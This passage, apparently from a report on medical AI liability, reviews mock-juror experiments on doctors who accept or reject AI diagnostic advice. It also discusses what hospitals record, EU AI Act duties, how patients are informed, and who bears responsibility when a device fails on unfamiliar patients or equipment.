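Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested Price's prediction on US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times as much. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

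Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with adults in the United States and Germany, and in 2023–24 with German hospital doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

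| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

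Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the AI and ordinary practice. A clinician who distrusts a device and gives the usual care is closer to the doctor in the last row. In the 2023 American sample, that doctor was rated only 0.13 points below one who accepted the unusual advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving standard care against the AI's advice earned the doctor no extra credit, so Price's prediction failed in the opposite direction from what a sceptical clinician might hope.

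Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting unusual advice statistically equivalent. Their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. For the Americans, that was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice. The confidence intervals are more informative. The American interval runs from −0.10 to 0.36, so any disadvantage in rejecting unusual advice is probably small. The interval for the German doctors runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so the disadvantage there could be sizeable.

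The penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies recruited through different companies and worded the question slightly differently. Both also excluded many participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The first excluded about a third of the Americans who finished the survey, and the second excluded nearly half of those who took part.

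Neither experiment varied the doctor's reason for rejecting the advice. A doctor who wrote that the AI's developers had never tested it on patients like this one might fare better than the table suggests. In both experiments the hospital already used the AI, so neither tested whether a hospital would be safer without it.

### Mock jurors on a missed scan

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to how most AI devices are used, in which a radiologist misses an abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for reading X-rays, 1,334 US adults read about a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether it had found what the radiologist missed.

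When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

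Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told about the AI's mistakes, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Half of the invented device's flags are also false alarms when it works. If it has failed, 86% are, but the hospital can give a jury the higher figure only if it has measured it. Local validation could therefore help to defend a doctor who overrode a flag.

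Liability may also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. The follow-up preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 participants who read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found fault with the radiologist who read it once and 53% with the one who read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

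The second reading did not help the patient, because the bleed was missed both times. Participants may have been rewarding visible effort, but the study did not explore their reasons, according to Penn State. AJMC (2026) adds that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

These percentages apply to patients who have already been harmed, but a doctor's total risk also depends on how many patients are harmed. Suppose doctors miss 20 of the invented hospital's 100 ill patients. If the device works and its errors are independent of the doctors' errors, it flags 18 of those 20. If the doctors override all 18 flags, every missed patient sues, and the brain-bleed percentages apply, the patients would win about 14 cases (18 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.50). If the doctors instead acted whenever they or the device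 suspected disease, they would miss two patients and lose about one case.

Fear of liability therefore pushes doctors to act on flags, which can help patients when a miss is deadly and treatment is safe. But acting whenever either the doctor or the device suspects a problem also leads to more false alarms, especially if the device has failed. None of these experiments asked jurors about a patient harmed by unnecessary treatment.

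### What each option leaves on record

A hospital's files usually include a device's flag, but they include a doctor's reason for distrusting it only if the doctor wrote it down. Without that note, a lawyer reviewing a missed diagnosis may find a correct warning and no sign that anyone considered it.

| Option | What to record at the time | How the file may look without it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone or from a group | The evidence, who decided, and when they will review the decision | The hospital had a useful device and left it unused |
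| Withhold from one patient | What made this scan doubtful and who read it instead | Staff forgot to run the device |
| Check the output | What the checker found before seeing the output, the final decision, and the reason for any change | Two people agreed, but one may have copied the other |
| Discount the output | The output, the reason for doubt, and the doctor's own findings | The doctor ignored a warning |

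Discounting a device's output leaves the weakest record because it happens entirely in the doctor's head. A one-sentence note would often be enough to record the reason: "The device flagged the scan, but the hospital has not tested it on images from this machine, and two views show no lesion." The doctor has to write the note before the outcome is known, because a reason first given after a lawsuit begins will persuade few people. A department that has told all its doctors to discount a device should keep the dated instruction and the supporting evidence, so that each doctor need only refer to them.

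A record of a doctor's first answer can also count against them. In Chanda's dermatology study, physicians sometimes gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. With a real patient, the file would have shown that the doctor made the correct diagnosis and then abandoned it. First answers are still worth recording because they also reveal disagreements with the AI before anyone is harmed.

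IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, recommends that a hospital be able to show who reviews the system, what authority they have, what triggers them to intervene, whom they tell, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It does not count an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the developer's instructions.

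Article 26 will require hospitals to keep the device's automatic logs for a period suited to the device's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is too short to check many diagnoses. The Swedish breast-screening trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a clear mammogram, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not look up the device's output for most of those women.

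In a silent trial, doctors are deliberately not shown the device's flags, so they may miss a disease that the device correctly flagged. The hospital then has a record of a warning that nobody acted on. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide in writing whether someone outside the treating team will review urgent flags, and explain that it is running the trial because nobody yet knows whether the flags are reliable on its patients.

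### What to tell the patient

The AI Act will not generally require a hospital to tell patients that a diagnostic device was used to analyse their scan. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a system assists in decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include triaging emergency patients, so a hospital might have to tell patients about software that ranked them in the queue but not about software used to analyse their X-ray. National laws on consent and data protection may require more.

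Patients may also judge a doctor's use of AI differently than doctors do. In the pooled analysis by Tacconelli and colleagues, German doctors rated the fictional doctor's decisions 0.67 points higher than American adults did, and German adults rated them 0.19 points lower. The team suggests that this gap could inform how doctors obtain consent. Doctors may need to explain choices to patients even when hospital staff consider them routine.

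An explanation matters most when the doubt affects the patient's own decision. If the hospital withholds the device from a patient, the doctor could tell them that it has not been tested on people like them, that a radiologist will read the scan instead, and whether this will take longer. If the device flags a patient but the doctor trusts the flag less than usual, the patient may want to choose between a biopsy now and another scan in three months. Telling them "The computer found something, but we don't trust it" would only frighten them. The doctor could instead say that about one in three flagged patients turns out to be ill, the figure for the invented device when it has a 70% chance of working, and record the patient's choice in the file.

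### Answering for a mismatch nobody could see

Ramanathan and Trayanova stress that clinicians remain responsible for using AI appropriately, but warn that a deep-learning device's behaviour may be hard to anticipate when equipment or patients change. A doctor could fairly object to being held responsible for a mismatch between device and patients that labels don't disclose and detection software often misses. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) in Medical Devices* (2020) quotes Price on algorithms for which even the programmers do not know exactly which factors produce a decision.

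Negligence law should in principle protect a doctor who had no way of knowing that an AI device might fail on a patient. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a Romanian review of the medical and legal issues, says that responsibility usually falls on a person who could have anticipated and prevented the harm but did not, and that this person is hard to identify when several people contribute to a diagnosis. A radiologist with no sign that a scan was unusual would not be at fault for failing to suspect the device, but would still be responsible for their own reading of the scan.

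The experiments are only partly reassuring for doctors. In Tobia's study, the two decisions participants found most reasonable were ones where the doctor followed advice that turned out to be wrong. But half of Bernstein's participants blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed, even though the AI had missed it too. They may have thought any competent radiologist would have seen it, whatever the device reported.

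The objection is much weaker for a hospital or a manufacturer. The hospital knows when it replaced a scanner, can count the device's flags each week, and can run a four-week test. The manufacturer knows which patients and machines its images came from. It makes sense to hold each responsible for the mismatches it could have found, and the duties on input data and monitoring in Article 26 begin to do this for hospitals.

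However, holding people liable for what they knew can discourage them from finding out. Suppose the invented hospital installs software that warns of unusual scans, and the device is right for 70% of the patients whose scans trigger a warning. A doctor who follows the device despite a warning will usually be right, but a jury will hear about a patient for whom it was wrong. The hospital's lawyers might conclude that having no warnings and no local test results is safer. That would protect the hospital poorly. A device that has failed will keep harming patients, any of whom may sue, and as more hospitals test their devices, the failure to test will become harder to defend.
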